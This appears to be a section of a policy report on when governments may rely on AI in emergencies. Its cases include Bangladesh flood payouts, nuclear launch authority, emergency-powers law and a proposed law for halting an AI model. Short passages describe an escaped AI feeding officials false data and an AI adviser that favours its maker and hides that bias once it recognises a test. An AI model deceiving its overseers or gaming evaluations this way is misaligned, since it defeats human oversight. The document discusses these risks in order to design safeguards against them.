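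An escaped AI system might also interfere directly with the advice officials receive. In one run of Robot Insurgency, players pointed out that the rogue agent would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If officials consulted an AI adviser over the same networks, it could receive false data, or they could be consulting a different system without knowing it, and the answers might still read well.

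### Independent checks that could be ready in time

The European Commission has already prepared part of an independent check. In June 2026 it appointed a panel of 60 experts for two-year terms. Most work in universities, and they have published declarations of interest, according to the Commission. The Commission can appoint panel members to test a model without inviting applications. Its procedural rules also let it demand the same access that the company's employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can require the company to turn off logging that would let the company follow the tests.

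These powers would let the Commission test a model without relying on the company's description of it. But the Commission must first issue a decision that specifies the technical means of access and a deadline, and the experts then need time to run the tests. In an emergency lasting hours, testing would help only if the experts already had access and had practised using it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models, which might provide continuing access.

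It is also hard to find experts who are both knowledgeable and independent, because people who know a company's models well have often worked with the company. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. This flexibility is useful because a strict ban could leave nobody able to finish the tests in time. Pairing an expert who knows the model with one who has no ties to its maker might be a reasonable compromise.

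A second AI adviser would be quicker to consult. A government could keep a model from another company on its own computers, disconnected from the internet, and ask it to look for mistakes in the first system's advice. This helps less if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a serious problem 20% of the time. Both would miss it only 4% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, but about 11% of the time if half of each system's misses came from a shared weakness. Different developers may train their models on much of the same text, so officials should not assume the lower figure.

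Before an emergency, officials can also test whether an AI adviser favours its maker by changing the name of the company involved. They could write 40 descriptions of incidents and give each one to the adviser twice, once naming its maker and once naming a competitor. If the advice differed in 20 pairs and was more lenient towards the maker in 15 of them, that would suggest bias, because an unbiased adviser would favour its maker in 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time. The test would take minutes to run once somebody had written the cases. A capable model might recognise the test and hide its bias, so finding no bias would be weaker evidence than finding some.

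Some checks do not need AI. In the data-centre example, a technician could confirm which machines were running, and the cloud companies could compare the AI system's map with their billing records and electricity use. The government would need secure communications to reach those people and an up-to-date list of whom to call. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems. They thought the United States had not yet done the work to make such a plan.

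If none of these checks is ready, officials can still use AI to search records and suggest where to look. They should be much slower to accept its advice that a drastic measure is necessary or that no action is needed. Disconnecting the government's own backups from the internet is sensible even if the adviser is wrong, but cutting off several thousand businesses for four days is justified only if the adviser is right about where the copies are.

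## Decisions authorised in advance: flood relief in Bangladesh and nuclear launch

The European officials in the simulated cyber crisis might have needed less debate if thresholds had been agreed beforehand. A legislature can go further and consent in advance to a particular action if a stated condition is met. This kind of advance consent is a version of Scarry's case for thinking ahead, and it is the strongest answer to the floor argument. The UN has tried something similar for floods in Bangladesh.

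### Relief money released by a forecast

The Jamuna river floods parts of northern Bangladesh most years and does great damage every few years. Aid agencies used to wait for the damage, work out who needed help and then raise money. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that cash from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) reached households 100 days after the 2019 flood peaked.

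In 2020 the UN arranged to pay for flood relief in Bangladesh before the flood. Agencies took about two months to agree on a plan (*Anticipatory Humanitarian Action*, 2020). The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) set aside $5.34 million. Of this, $4.25 million went to the World Food Programme (WFP), mainly for payments of $53 per household. The rest was for animal feed, storage drums and health supplies for women and girls.

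The plan had two triggers, both tied to one river gauge. Agencies would start preparing if a ten-day forecast gave a more than 50% chance that the flow would stay above 100,000 cubic metres per second for three days. They would pay out if Bangladesh's own forecasting centre predicted, five days ahead, that the water would rise more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, explains the 0.85-metre threshold. Villagers had told researchers that they have to leave home when water reaches the floor of the house, at about one metre above the danger level. Five-day forecasts were typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the planners set the trigger 15 centimetres lower.

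| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June | The UN's senior official in Bangladesh, the Resident Coordinator, and the agencies endorse the plan |
| 26 June | The UN's head of emergency relief approves it |
| 4 July | The ten-day forecast passes the first threshold, and CERF authorises spending within four hours |
| 11 July | The five-day forecast passes the second threshold |
| 14 July | More than half of the 23,434 households that WFP paid receive their cash |
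| 17 July | Forecast date of the flood peak at the gauge |
| 30 July | WFP makes the last payments |

Authorisation took four hours of the ten days between the first trigger and the first payments. Agencies spent most of the rest waiting for the second forecast and telephoning households to check their details. The Center for Global Development's *Cash Before Calamity* reports that WFP had built a register of households before the next big flood, in July 2024. Alhassan, writing for the website PreventionWeb, reports that CERF released $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the warning. The first households had their money the same day. Once authorisation took minutes, the remaining time savings came from doing more of the delivery work in advance too.

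### Benefits and false alarms

Pople and colleagues compared households that received the 2020 payment with others on the same lists that did not receive it because they had no working account with bKash, the mobile payment company WFP used. Three months later, children in the paid households were 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the day before, and the adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. In a smaller second survey, paid households were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. WFP did not choose the two groups at random, so people with working accounts may already have been better off in ways the researchers could not observe.

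That study compared early cash with no cash. To measure the effect of speed alone, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, randomly assigned 438 villages in Bangladesh and Nepal to receive payment within days of the flood peak or the same payment at least a month later. Soon after the flood, households paid early scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and reported better mental health. Once the others had been paid, the two groups were about equal and stayed that way. Early payment therefore made the worst weeks easier without leaving people worse off later, a real but fairly modest gain.

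The forecasts were often wrong. Hassan applied the thresholds to river records going back to 1987. The first trigger would have gone off five times, but the river reached the second threshold after only two of those. The trigger would also have given no early warning of three of the five floods that reached the second threshold.

Agencies could live with this because a false alarm at the first stage costs little. If acting on a warning costs C whether or not the flood comes, and prevents harm H if it does, then acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of a flood, p, satisfies

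p > C/H

Later versions of the plan let agencies spend 10–15% of their money on preparation, which would have been $0.5–0.8 million in 2020. A 40% chance of a severe flood is probably enough to justify spending that much. A mistaken payout would still leave a poor family with an extra $53, so it would not be a complete waste.

*How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?* (Scott, 2023) reports that in 2022 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization bought perishable fodder because it expected the forecast to reach the trigger threshold. The forecast stayed below it, and CERF did not refund the cost.

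By then the Resident Coordinator could also stop a payout after the river forecast had crossed the threshold. Most of the people Scott interviewed liked having a human check, partly because there had been near misses in 2021 and 2022. Payment remains the default, so an official cannot delay it by doing nothing. Scott warns that politics could influence the decision to stop a payout, and recommends written rules on who may make that decision and on what information.

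### Who agreed to the plan

The plan was agreed by UN officials and aid agencies, none of them elected by Bangladeshi voters. The government's forecasting centre supplied one of the two forecasts, but most of Scott's interviewees talked of "informing" ministries about the plan, not of designing it with them. The first trigger came eight days after approval, which left no time to consult communities. WFP staff telephoned 38,000 households that July to check names and accounts, but did not tell them a flood was coming.

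So the public did not consent, directly or through its representatives, although villagers helped set the trigger by describing when they leave home. The lack of consent matters less for relief than it would for a shutdown, because nobody has to accept the $53. The people with a grievance were those who got nothing. WFP reached about 14,600 households by telephone but did not pay them, mainly because they lacked a working bKash account. Many probably had an account with another company. The plan allowed no changes after the trigger, so these families could not get the decision reversed before the water arrived.

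A telephone survey, 60 Decibels' *Collective Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Monsoon Flooding*, found that recipients were highly satisfied. It covered only people who had received help, so it provides little evidence of whether their neighbours thought the plan was fair. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Pre-Crisis Assessment of Monsoon Flooding in Bangladesh* (2023) describes a better-timed survey, conducted before a flood, of at-risk people's preparations and preferences. Bangladesh's parliament could go further by debating the plan each spring and publishing the lists of recipients, so that families left off them could complain before the monsoon.

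### A flood that the plan did not cover

In June 2022 a flash flood devastated north-eastern Bangladesh. The plan covered only river floods in five districts along the Jamuna, so it released no money, though agencies had supplies ready. CERF sent money through its ordinary emergency channel instead. Afterwards many agencies wanted more freedom, and one of Scott's interviewees said, "we want to be able to change the goalposts". But if agencies can spend the money on any disaster anywhere, someone has to choose between disasters during the emergency, which uses up some of the time saved by agreeing in advance.

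Agencies can instead write another rule for the next flood of that kind. In April 2026 the World Food Programme (WFP) activated a plan for flash floods in two north-eastern districts and gave cash to about 122,000 people, according to its *Anticipatory Action Activation*. Flash floods are hard to predict, so WFP checked rainfall forecasts as well as river levels to avoid false alarms. The day before the activation, water already covered crops in one of the districts. The Anticipatory Action Technical Working Group's *Anticipatory Action Mechanisms in Bangladesh* (2026) lists 24 plans for eight kinds of hazard, with $37.5 million set aside.

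Some newer plans rely on AI. In Adamawa State, Nigeria, a UN-backed plan uses forecasts from Google's Flood Hub, an AI system, alongside the global model used in Bangladesh. The plan released $7 million in September 2025, and WFP delivered cash to more than 83,500 people within 72 hours, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025). According to Diaz and Royz, the charity GiveDirectly also used Flood Hub to pay families in Bangladesh before a flood.

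An AI forecast can thus release money without anyone assessing that particular payout. This is a high level of reliance, but people have chosen the action, the amount and the threshold, and the AI supplies only the forecast. However, the threshold was set to allow for one forecaster's errors. If Bangladesh's forecasts had been wrong by only five centimetres, the planners would, by the same reasoning, have set the trigger at 0.95 metres above the danger level instead of 0.85. A government that switches to a new model therefore changes what it has authorised, even if it keeps the wording of the rule.

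### The president's authority to launch nuclear weapons

The United States has also decided in advance how it would launch nuclear weapons, so that it can act within minutes. The president alone can give the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), neither military advisers nor Congress has to agree, and the advisers must pass on and carry out the order.

A president would normally consult the military chiefs first. The options are in a briefcase known as the "football", and the president uses a card of secret codes to prove their identity. An officer at Strategic Command, which controls the weapons, confirms that the order came from the president but does not assess whether it is a good one. SpaceWar reports that a land-based missile could launch as little as two minutes after the order, and a submarine's missile after 15. Nobody votes on the order,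 and the people it would kill cannot appeal. Officers should refuse a plainly illegal order, but the procedure does not assign anyone to review whether an order is legal.

The usual justification is the threat of a surprise attack. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast could take much less. After the military detected the launch and briefed the president, the president would have perhaps ten minutes or less to fire American land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them.

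But the president can also order a first strike, when no missiles are on their way and the United States chooses the timing. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this sole authority mostly to policy tradition. A 1948 National Security Council document left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". The rule predates the threat now used to justify it, since the Soviet Union did not test a nuclear weapon until 1949.

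*Unchecked and Unbalanced?* examines proposals to give more people a say in nuclear launches, including one to require Congress to approve any first use. A milder reform would require a second official to agree. That would take minutes if the official already knew the options, and a president considering a first strike would usually have much longer. Opponents worry that an adversary might doubt American threats, or that two officials might disagree just as an enemy was preparing to fire. The second approval could be nominal if it came from the defense secretary, whom the president can dismiss for refusing, but the president cannot dismiss the vice president.

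### Promises to keep humans in control

AI could confirm or dismiss a warning of attack sooner, leaving the president more of those ten minutes to decide. It could also make a false alarm look very convincing. Governments have responded mainly by promising that people will stay in control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

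| State | Statement |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | In 2022, promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China | In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | In 2026, told other treaty members that human judgement plays a decisive role |
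| India | In February 2026, said that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The Trump administration repeated the American promise in May 2026. The promise's 2022 wording is stronger than the joint statement with China because it covers the information a leader receives as well as the final decision. But as of July 2026, these states had not agreed on definitions and were not discussing how to enforce the principle. Support for wider rules is also limited. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a 2026 summit signed a declaration that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

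A president who ordered a launch four minutes after an AI system reported an attack would arguably have kept most of these promises. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* sets a higher standard, under which leaders should know which assessments came from AI, be able to question them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. The United States could gain that time without new technology by deciding not to launch on a warning alone and relying on the submarines that would survive an attack, but it would then risk losing its land-based missiles.

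### How the two arrangements differ

| | Flood plan of 2020 | Nuclear launch authority |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Set payments and supplies in five districts, up to $5.34 million | Any use of nuclear weapons |
| Condition | A forecast water level at one gauge | The president's judgement |
| Result of a mistake | Some people receive help they did not need | Mass death that nobody can undo |
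| Limit | One guaranteed payout in two years | None |
| Who can revise it | UN officials and the agencies | The president, and Congress to a disputed extent |

The last entry is uncertain because the US Constitution gives war powers to both Congress and the president and does not clearly settle who controls nuclear use (Brookings, 2020).

Only the flood plan is advance authorisation in the strict sense. Officials have prepared the nuclear options and the codes, but nobody has approved a particular strike in response to a particular event. The nuclear arrangement sets who decides and how quickly, but leaves everything else to that one person during the crisis. It is even looser than the 1932 statute that the Federal Reserve used to rescue AIG, which limited officials to lending.

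The formula for false alarms supports the same conclusion. With floods, C is small and H is large, so even a doubtful forecast can justify acting. With a launch on warning, C is a nuclear war, and firing back would not stop the missiles already in flight, so hardly any forecast could be certain enough to justify an automatic response.

The flood planners also had unusually good evidence. They could set their threshold using 55 years of water levels, and villagers could tell them what each extra half metre does to a house. Nobody has comparable records for AI emergencies, so a first threshold would be partly a guess. That is a good reason for it to trigger only a mild, short measure.

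### A temporary halt to an AI model

Suppose a legislature wants the government to be able to suspend public access to an AI model within hours if ordinary users discover how to make the model break into hospital computers. The legislature could pass a law modelled on the flood plan, with these terms.

| What the law has to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| The condition | The model breaks into a standard copy of a hospital network in at least three of ten attempts |
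| Who confirms it | Two laboratories with no financial ties to the developer |
| Who gives the order | A named minister, who may refuse but must publish reasons either way |
| What stops | Public access to that version of the model, except for users whom the law has exempted in advance |
| How long it lasts | 72 hours, unless the legislature votes to extend it |
| How to challenge it | A judge on call rules within 24 hours |
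| What follows | A public report within 30 days, and compensation if the laboratories were wrong |
| When the law expires | After two years |

The law could also copy the two-stage trigger. If someone reports the flaw at 9 a.m. on Monday and the first laboratory confirms it by noon, the minister warns legislators and the businesses that use the model. The businesses can then switch to another system or prepare an objection. If the second laboratory agrees at 6 p.m., the halt starts at 7 p.m. and ends at 7 p.m. on Thursday. A business that wins its case by Tuesday evening gets the model back two days early. The response takes ten hours, and the legislature has already debated every part of it except whether this flaw meets the condition.

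Requiring two laboratories to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real flaws. If each laboratory wrongly confirms 10% of false reports and misses 10% of real flaws, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair would wrongly confirm only 1% of false reports but fail to confirm 19% of real flaws. How many needless halts to accept in order to catch one more dangerous flaw is a political choice that legislators can make when they write the law.

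The expiry date forces legislators to look at the law again, but they may not review it carefully. The IFRC records that in 2026 the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society had not finished revising its flood protocol and asked for an extension to 31 October with the same activities. That is reasonable for river flooding, but an AI law renewed unchanged after two years could rely on a test that every new model passes or none does. The laboratories would therefore need to recalibrate the test whenever developers release a much more capable model.

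The halt would also not affect a model that people can download and run themselves, or copies already running on rented computers. Drafters could try to cover such cases by replacing the hospital test with "any serious danger from AI". The minister would then decide during the crisis whether a serious danger existed, so the legislature would have consented to little more than the minister's judgement. For dangers that nobody has listed, the legislature could instead let the minister act for a few hours while members assemble, and require their approval for anything longer.

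## What the cases share, and a test for relying more heavily on AI

The table compares the six cases. Its last row covers only the flood plan, because no president has used the nuclear launch procedure.

| Case | Time available | Where the time went | Reliance on AI | When consent came | How people could challenge the decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Uncertain, with markets falling | Mostly bargaining and voting in Congress | None | During the crisis, by vote | Congress could refuse, and did once | A law with more safeguards, but an unpopular one |
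| British lockdown, 2020 | Days, once cases were doubling fast | Mostly poor data, wrong estimates and hesitation | None, but heavy use of expert models | Through a general law from 1984, with a debate 39 days after the order | A court case that outlasted the rules | A late lockdown and a disputed number of avoidable deaths |
| Targeting in Iran, 2026 | As long as commanders chose, for fixed sites | Minutes per target, by some accounts | AI recommended and officers approved | Nobody votes on single targets | Only from inside the military | Over 13,000 targets in 38 days, and a school destroyed |
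| Humanities grants, 2025 | No real deadline | 21 days to cancel, 400 more to a ruling | ChatGPT labelled grants and officials adopted the labels | Never | A lawsuit afterwards | Unlawful, subject to appeal |
| Simulated AI emergencies | About a week in one scenario | Finding the culprit and checking technical claims | None in the exercises for officials | Nobody played a legislature | Nobody played a court | Players had no ready plan |
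| Flood relief in Bangladesh, 2020 | About ten days | Waiting for a second forecast and checking names | None, though a forecast released the money | Officials agreed beforehand, without a public vote | No changes after the trigger | Most payments went out before the forecast peak, with modest benefits |

The floor argument is about a government that knows what to do but has to wait for people to agree. Only the bank rescue looked like that. In Britain and in the exercises, the main difficulty was working out what was happening, and AI can help most with that.

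But a short wait for consent may only mean that nobody asked for it. Ministers did not need Parliament's approval before imposing the lockdown, so Parliament did not delay it. Officials were able to cancel the humanities grants in three weeks because they ignored the procedure. If governments had sought consent in all six cases, getting it might have been the slowest step in several.

Challenges mostly came too late to help. The House of Representatives stopped the first version of the bank rescue. But courts and inquiries acted only after the lockdown rules had ended, the school had been hit or the fellowships had lapsed, though grantees could still hope to get their money back.

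The two government decisions that actually used AI recommendations were also the hardest to justify as urgent. Both came from the same US administration, which had cut civilian-protection staff in one case and overruled the responsible official in the other. With only these two cases, the effect of the software can't be separated from the habits of the people using it, so they don't show that AI was the cause.

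### What human rights law allows in an emergency

Human rights treaties already limit what a government may do in an emergency. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some of its obligations during a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and must tell the Council of Europe what it has done and why. It may never suspend the bans on torture, slavery and retrospective punishment, and it may not suspend the right to life except for deaths from lawful acts of war.

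According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), judges consider whether ordinary laws would have been enough, whether the measure was a genuine response to the emergency, whether officials kept the need for it under review, and whether courts could check it. Judges mainly go by what the government knew at the time, so they do not condemn a measure merely because the danger later proved smaller than it had seemed. They become stricter as the danger fades.

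In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), one of the guide's cases, the Court considered a simplified procedure that Turkey introduced after the failed coup of July 2016 to dismiss public employees immediately. The Court was prepared to accept this for people who had clearly taken part in the coup. It ruled against Turkey because the national courts that later heard Pişkin's case had not examined his arguments in any depth. A very fast decision can therefore be acceptable if a court reviews it properly afterwards, which supports the weaker form of premise 4.

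The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) interpret a similar clause in a worldwide treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Legal experts wrote the principles, which do not bind states but are more specific than Article 15. They require a measure's severity, duration and geographical reach to be strictly necessary and proportionate to the threat. The legislature must review the need for the measure promptly and then periodically. People who think the measure goes too far must have an effective remedy, and the government's own view of what is necessary is not conclusive.

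These texts differ on dangers that have not yet arrived. Under the Siracusa Principles, a state may not act merely on "an apprehension of potential danger". The European Court of Human Rights accepts that a threat must be actual or imminent, but says a state need not wait for disaster to strike. An AI forecast that a model will probably escape within a month would describe a danger somewhere between potential and imminent. A government could use such a forecast to justify inspections and backups more easily than a shutdown.

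Both texts concern the suspension of rights, which many emergency decisions, such as the bank rescue, do not involve. The texts' idea of necessity still applies to AI. Before a government lets a system decide more, it should have to show that a lower level of reliance would be too slow.

In practice, judges give national authorities wide latitude to decide whether an emergency exists, and have never explicitly required one to be temporary. Some claims have still failed. In 1969 a European human rights commission rejected the emergency claimed by Greece's military government, and in 2021 Armenia failed to persuade the Court that demonstrations after an election had threatened the life of the nation.

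### How long emergency powers last

In the United States, national emergencies end by default, but presidents often renew them. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one from the 1933 bank crisis, according to Little on the History channel's website. In 1976, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which ended those four. The act also made later emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains.

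The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 emergencies up to 24 June 2026. Presidents had renewed at least 44 that were still in force, and 24 of those were more than ten years old. The oldest, from November 1979, blocks Iranian government property.

Most of the 44 support sanctions against foreign governments, groups or individuals. Presidents have a reason to keep useful sanctions, and these harm few American voters, so the figures probably exaggerate how long powers over people at home would last. An emergency that President Bush declared after Hurricane Katrina ended in eight weeks. The COVID-19 emergency lasted just over three years, until a congressional resolution ended it. But the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which includes the power to call up military reserves, is still in force, according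 to *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026).

Europe has had similar trouble. The civil-liberties network Liberties reported in 2022 that many of its member organisations said governments had kept their pandemic powers after the crisis had passed.

An expiry date does little if the person who holds the power can also renew it. Congress originally reserved the right to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) points out that Congress now in effect needs two-thirds of each house to overcome a veto.

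Having a legislature decide on renewals helps, but legislators can also renew out of habit. Israel's parliament can extend the country's state of emergency each year, and Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how those renewals became routine.

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to break this habit in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then extend its powers for about two months. The next extension would need 60% of the votes, then 70%, then 80% for every later one, so a government that started an emergency with only its supporters' votes would soon need its opponents' votes to continue it.

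The votes to renew Britain's Coronavirus Act show that the effect of a supermajority rule depends on how the legislature counts support. Of the MPs who voted, 93% supported renewal in September 2020 and 86% in March 2021, so the powers would have survived an 80% threshold. As a share of all 650 seats in the Commons, support was only 51% and 74%. Under an 80% rule based on seats, both renewals would have failed, but absent MPs would have counted as opponents.

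Ackerman's rule also has a drawback, because at the 80% stage just over a fifth of the legislature could end a power that the country still needed, or demand something unrelated in return for its votes, as some members of Congress probably did with the tax breaks of 2008. That risk is easier to accept for heavier reliance on AI than for the emergency measure itself, because if members refuse to extend the reliance on AI, the government can keep the measure and go back to making decisions more slowly.

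### Conditions for heavier reliance

The legal limits and the six cases suggest what a government should establish before it lets AI determine more of a crisis decision:

1. The law allows the measure, and gives the person ordering it the power to do so.
2. Someone who does not stand to gain power or money has confirmed the danger, and has recorded what harm to expect if the government waits.
3. A lower level of reliance would be too slow to prevent that harm.
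4. A named official has enough time, independent evidence and freedom to refuse the recommendation, or the legislature has already authorised that specific action under a stated condition.
5. People affected can challenge the measure while a ruling could still help them. If some effects are irreversible, either the challenge comes first or the legislature has debated those effects in advance.
6. The measure and the heavier reliance on AI each have their own end date, and only the legislature can extend them.

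The grant cancellations fail the first condition, so nothing else about them needs to be considered. The strike on the school in Minab fails the third, because the building was a fixed target. The flood plan meets most of the conditions but fails the fifth, because families without a working account could not get onto the list in time.

The fifth condition will sometimes be impossible to meet. If an escaped model is minutes away from disabling a power grid and no legislature has considered the problem, a government may have to do irreversible damage without hearing from anyone affected. The official who orders it may be justified, as in Locke's example of the fire, but should not claim that the owners were heard.

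### Is the time saved worth the risk?

Even when all the conditions hold, heavier reliance may not be worthwhile. It pays only if

w × s > e × h + v

Here w is the harm done by each day of delay, s is the number of days saved, e is the added chance of error, h is the harm an error would do, and v is the loss of legitimacy. Both s and e are measured against the slower decision that people would otherwise make.

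In the data-centre example, suppose that the escaped copies do $100 million of damage a day and that relying on the AI system's plan lets the government stop them five days sooner. Suppose also that the AI plan is five percentage points more likely than a slower human plan to shut down the wrong data centres. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars for two kinds of mistake, one that mostly interrupts business and one that permanently destroys hospital records.

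| | Mostly reversible mistake | Irreversible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by acting sooner | 100 × 5 = 500 | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Harm if the plan is wrong | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Added risk | 5% × 4,000 = 200 | 5% × 20,000 = 1,000 |
| Room left for the cost to legitimacy | 300 | None |

Heavier reliance on AI is worthwhile when the mistake is reversible and the loss of legitimacy is below 300. If the mistake is irreversible, heavier reliance isn't worthwhile even with no loss of legitimacy. The government could change that by cutting the added chance of error by more than half, to below 2.5 points, or by copying the hospital records first. If copying took one day, the plan would save four days instead of five, a benefit of 400. With the records safe, the harm of a mistake would fall back to 4,000, and heavier reliance would be worthwhile if the loss of legitimacy were below 200.

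The days saved, s, must shorten the whole response, not just the analysis. If AI finishes the plan five days early but the legislature still meets on Friday, s is zero. In the bank rescue, s would have been small.

The daily harm of delay may also rise. If it starts at 100 and grows as fast as an epidemic that doubles every three days, five days of delay cause about 840 in harm, compared with 500 at a constant rate. That would leave much more room in the reversible case, though still not enough in the irreversible one. An official who wrongly assumes a constant rate will tend to wait too long.

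A government should apply the inequality separately to each increase in reliance. Suppose AI has already produced the plan, and the government must decide whether to let it act without waiting two hours for a minister's decision. At 100 a day, waiting two hours adds a loss of about 8. If the minister would catch enough mistakes to lower the chance of error by one percentage point, removing the minister adds an expected loss of 40. Most of the benefit in this example comes from faster analysis, and removing the minister's approval would make the decision worse. The result would change if the damage came within minutes, as when malicious software spreads through a network. Automatically isolating infected machines could then make sense, especially if someone can reconnect them the next day.

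### Estimating the numbers

The added chance of error is hard to know for rare crises, but tests can set an upper limit on it. A system that made a serious mistake in 5% of cases would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 independent tests without making one. Sixty clean results are therefore fairly good evidence that a system's error rate is below 5%, and 120 would support a limit of 2.5%. This works only if the tests resemble the real emergency, which is doubtful for a kind of crisis that nobody has seen. An official without such evidence should not use a small value for e just because the system's answers sound confident.

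Nobody can measure v in the same way, because surveys capture only perceived legitimacy. It is easier to work out the other terms first and then ask whether the remaining benefit justifies the loss of consent, accountability or contestation. In the reversible case, legislators would ask whether avoiding $300 million of expected damage justifies acting before they have voted. They could answer that kind of question in advance, when no minister is pressing them.

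Safeguards also restore some of the legitimacy lost by acting quickly, whether the safeguard is a vote held last year, a named official, a judge on call or a 24-hour limit. If people disobey an order because they consider it illegitimate, the resulting damage belongs with the other practical harms and should be left out of v to avoid counting it twice.

### If legitimacy is not for sale

Some people would reject the inequality because it treats a loss of legitimacy as one harm among others. They would say that a government without the right to give an order doesn't gain that right by preventing enough damage. Human rights law partly supports this view. The Siracusa Principles rule out torture and slavery even to save the life of the nation, so no value of w could justify either. Similarly, no saving could have given two DOGE officials a power that Congress had assigned to someone else.

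This is why the conditions come before the inequality. The law sets some absolute limits and allows a proportionate response within them, and the inequality applies only to choosing that response. Lost time for debate can usually be weighed this way, since most people accept that a fire chief may order an evacuation without a vote.

The objection still has force for someone who thinks that any coercive measure always requires prior consent. No calculation can refute that view, but it also forbids the evacuation unless a legislature has authorised it beforehand. The inequality has a weakness that is harder to excuse. It adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it could approve a plan that saves millions of people a little money by bankrupting a few hundred businesses. Compensation can repair some of that unfairness, and a government should include it in the plan from the start.

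### Leaders who invent an emergency

A leader who wants to skip a procedure can exaggerate w. On the first day of his second term, President Trump declared a national energy emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. Diamond points out that the administration was meanwhile obstructing wind power, and that its hostility contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned wind capacity. A government that feared a shortage would have had little reason to block new supply. Trump extended the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation.

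Declarations have also become more frequent. Presidents from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden, including Trump in his first term, declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists 11 from Trump between January 2025 and January 2026. In August, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026) announced another over the security of the power grid, on which Trump had also declared an emergency in 2020. Critics come from different sides of politics. Somin (2026), who calls for reform in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, writes from the libertarian Cato Institute, while Diamond works for an environmental law centre.

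AI could make exaggeration easier, since a model can write a convincing case for urgency in minutes. The second condition is meant to prevent this by having someone else confirm the danger and record the expected harm. American agencies must already publish their reasons when they claim good cause to skip public comment. A similar record for AI would let a court or an opposition party look for contradictions like the one over wind power.

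Courts can sometimes enforce such a requirement. The US Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026 because they went beyond what Congress had authorised. But judges often decline to decide whether an emergency is real, and some emergency powers require only that the president declare one. Diamond wants judges to look harder at the evidence when a government has a record of acting in bad faith. A legislature writing a new law on AI can avoid the problem more simply by making the trigger a fact that an independent laboratory can test.

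### Temporary reliance that stays

After a crisis, a government may keep relying on its AI system even though it has given up its emergency powers. The officials who used to do the work may have moved to other jobs or lost practice, and the slower process may no longer exist. Unlike an emergency decree, this dependence needs no renewal notice, so it would not appear in a list like the Brennan Center's.

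The risk belongs in v. Suppose each year of heavier reliance without justification causes a loss of legitimacy valued at 100. If there is a 30% chance that the reliance lasts ten years too long, the expected loss is 300, which uses up the entire margin in the example. The case for heavier reliance would be much stronger if the government could credibly promise to end it on time.

A separate end date makes the promise more credible, and so does keeping people able to do the work without AI. A finance ministry could have a human team handle a randomly chosen tenth of cases without AI. The team would stay in practice, and comparing its results with the system's would show how many errors each makes. This takes some extra time in normal years, but legislators who vote against an extension would know that people can take over the next day.

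### Adopting AI before the emergency

Governments may need to start using AI well before a crisis to use it safely during one. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, makes this argument about the US government. Agencies that adopt AI gradually have time to hire experts, test systems and learn from small mistakes. Those that wait may come under sudden pressure to automate after a disaster, and may rush testing and security. By then, the available systems may be more capable and more dangerous, and a few companies may dominate the market, so the government would be less able to bargain with them or oversee them.

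Vaintrob also warns that steady adoption could backfire, because officials may become less alert to the risks or want more automation than they can safely manage. The military's experience in Iran supports the warning. Officers were already familiar with Maven, but they still approved a school as a target. The grant cancellations are closer to the rushed adoption that Vaintrob fears. Early adoption may prevent failures like the cancellations, but it prevents failures like the approval of the school only if officials add checks as they use AI more.

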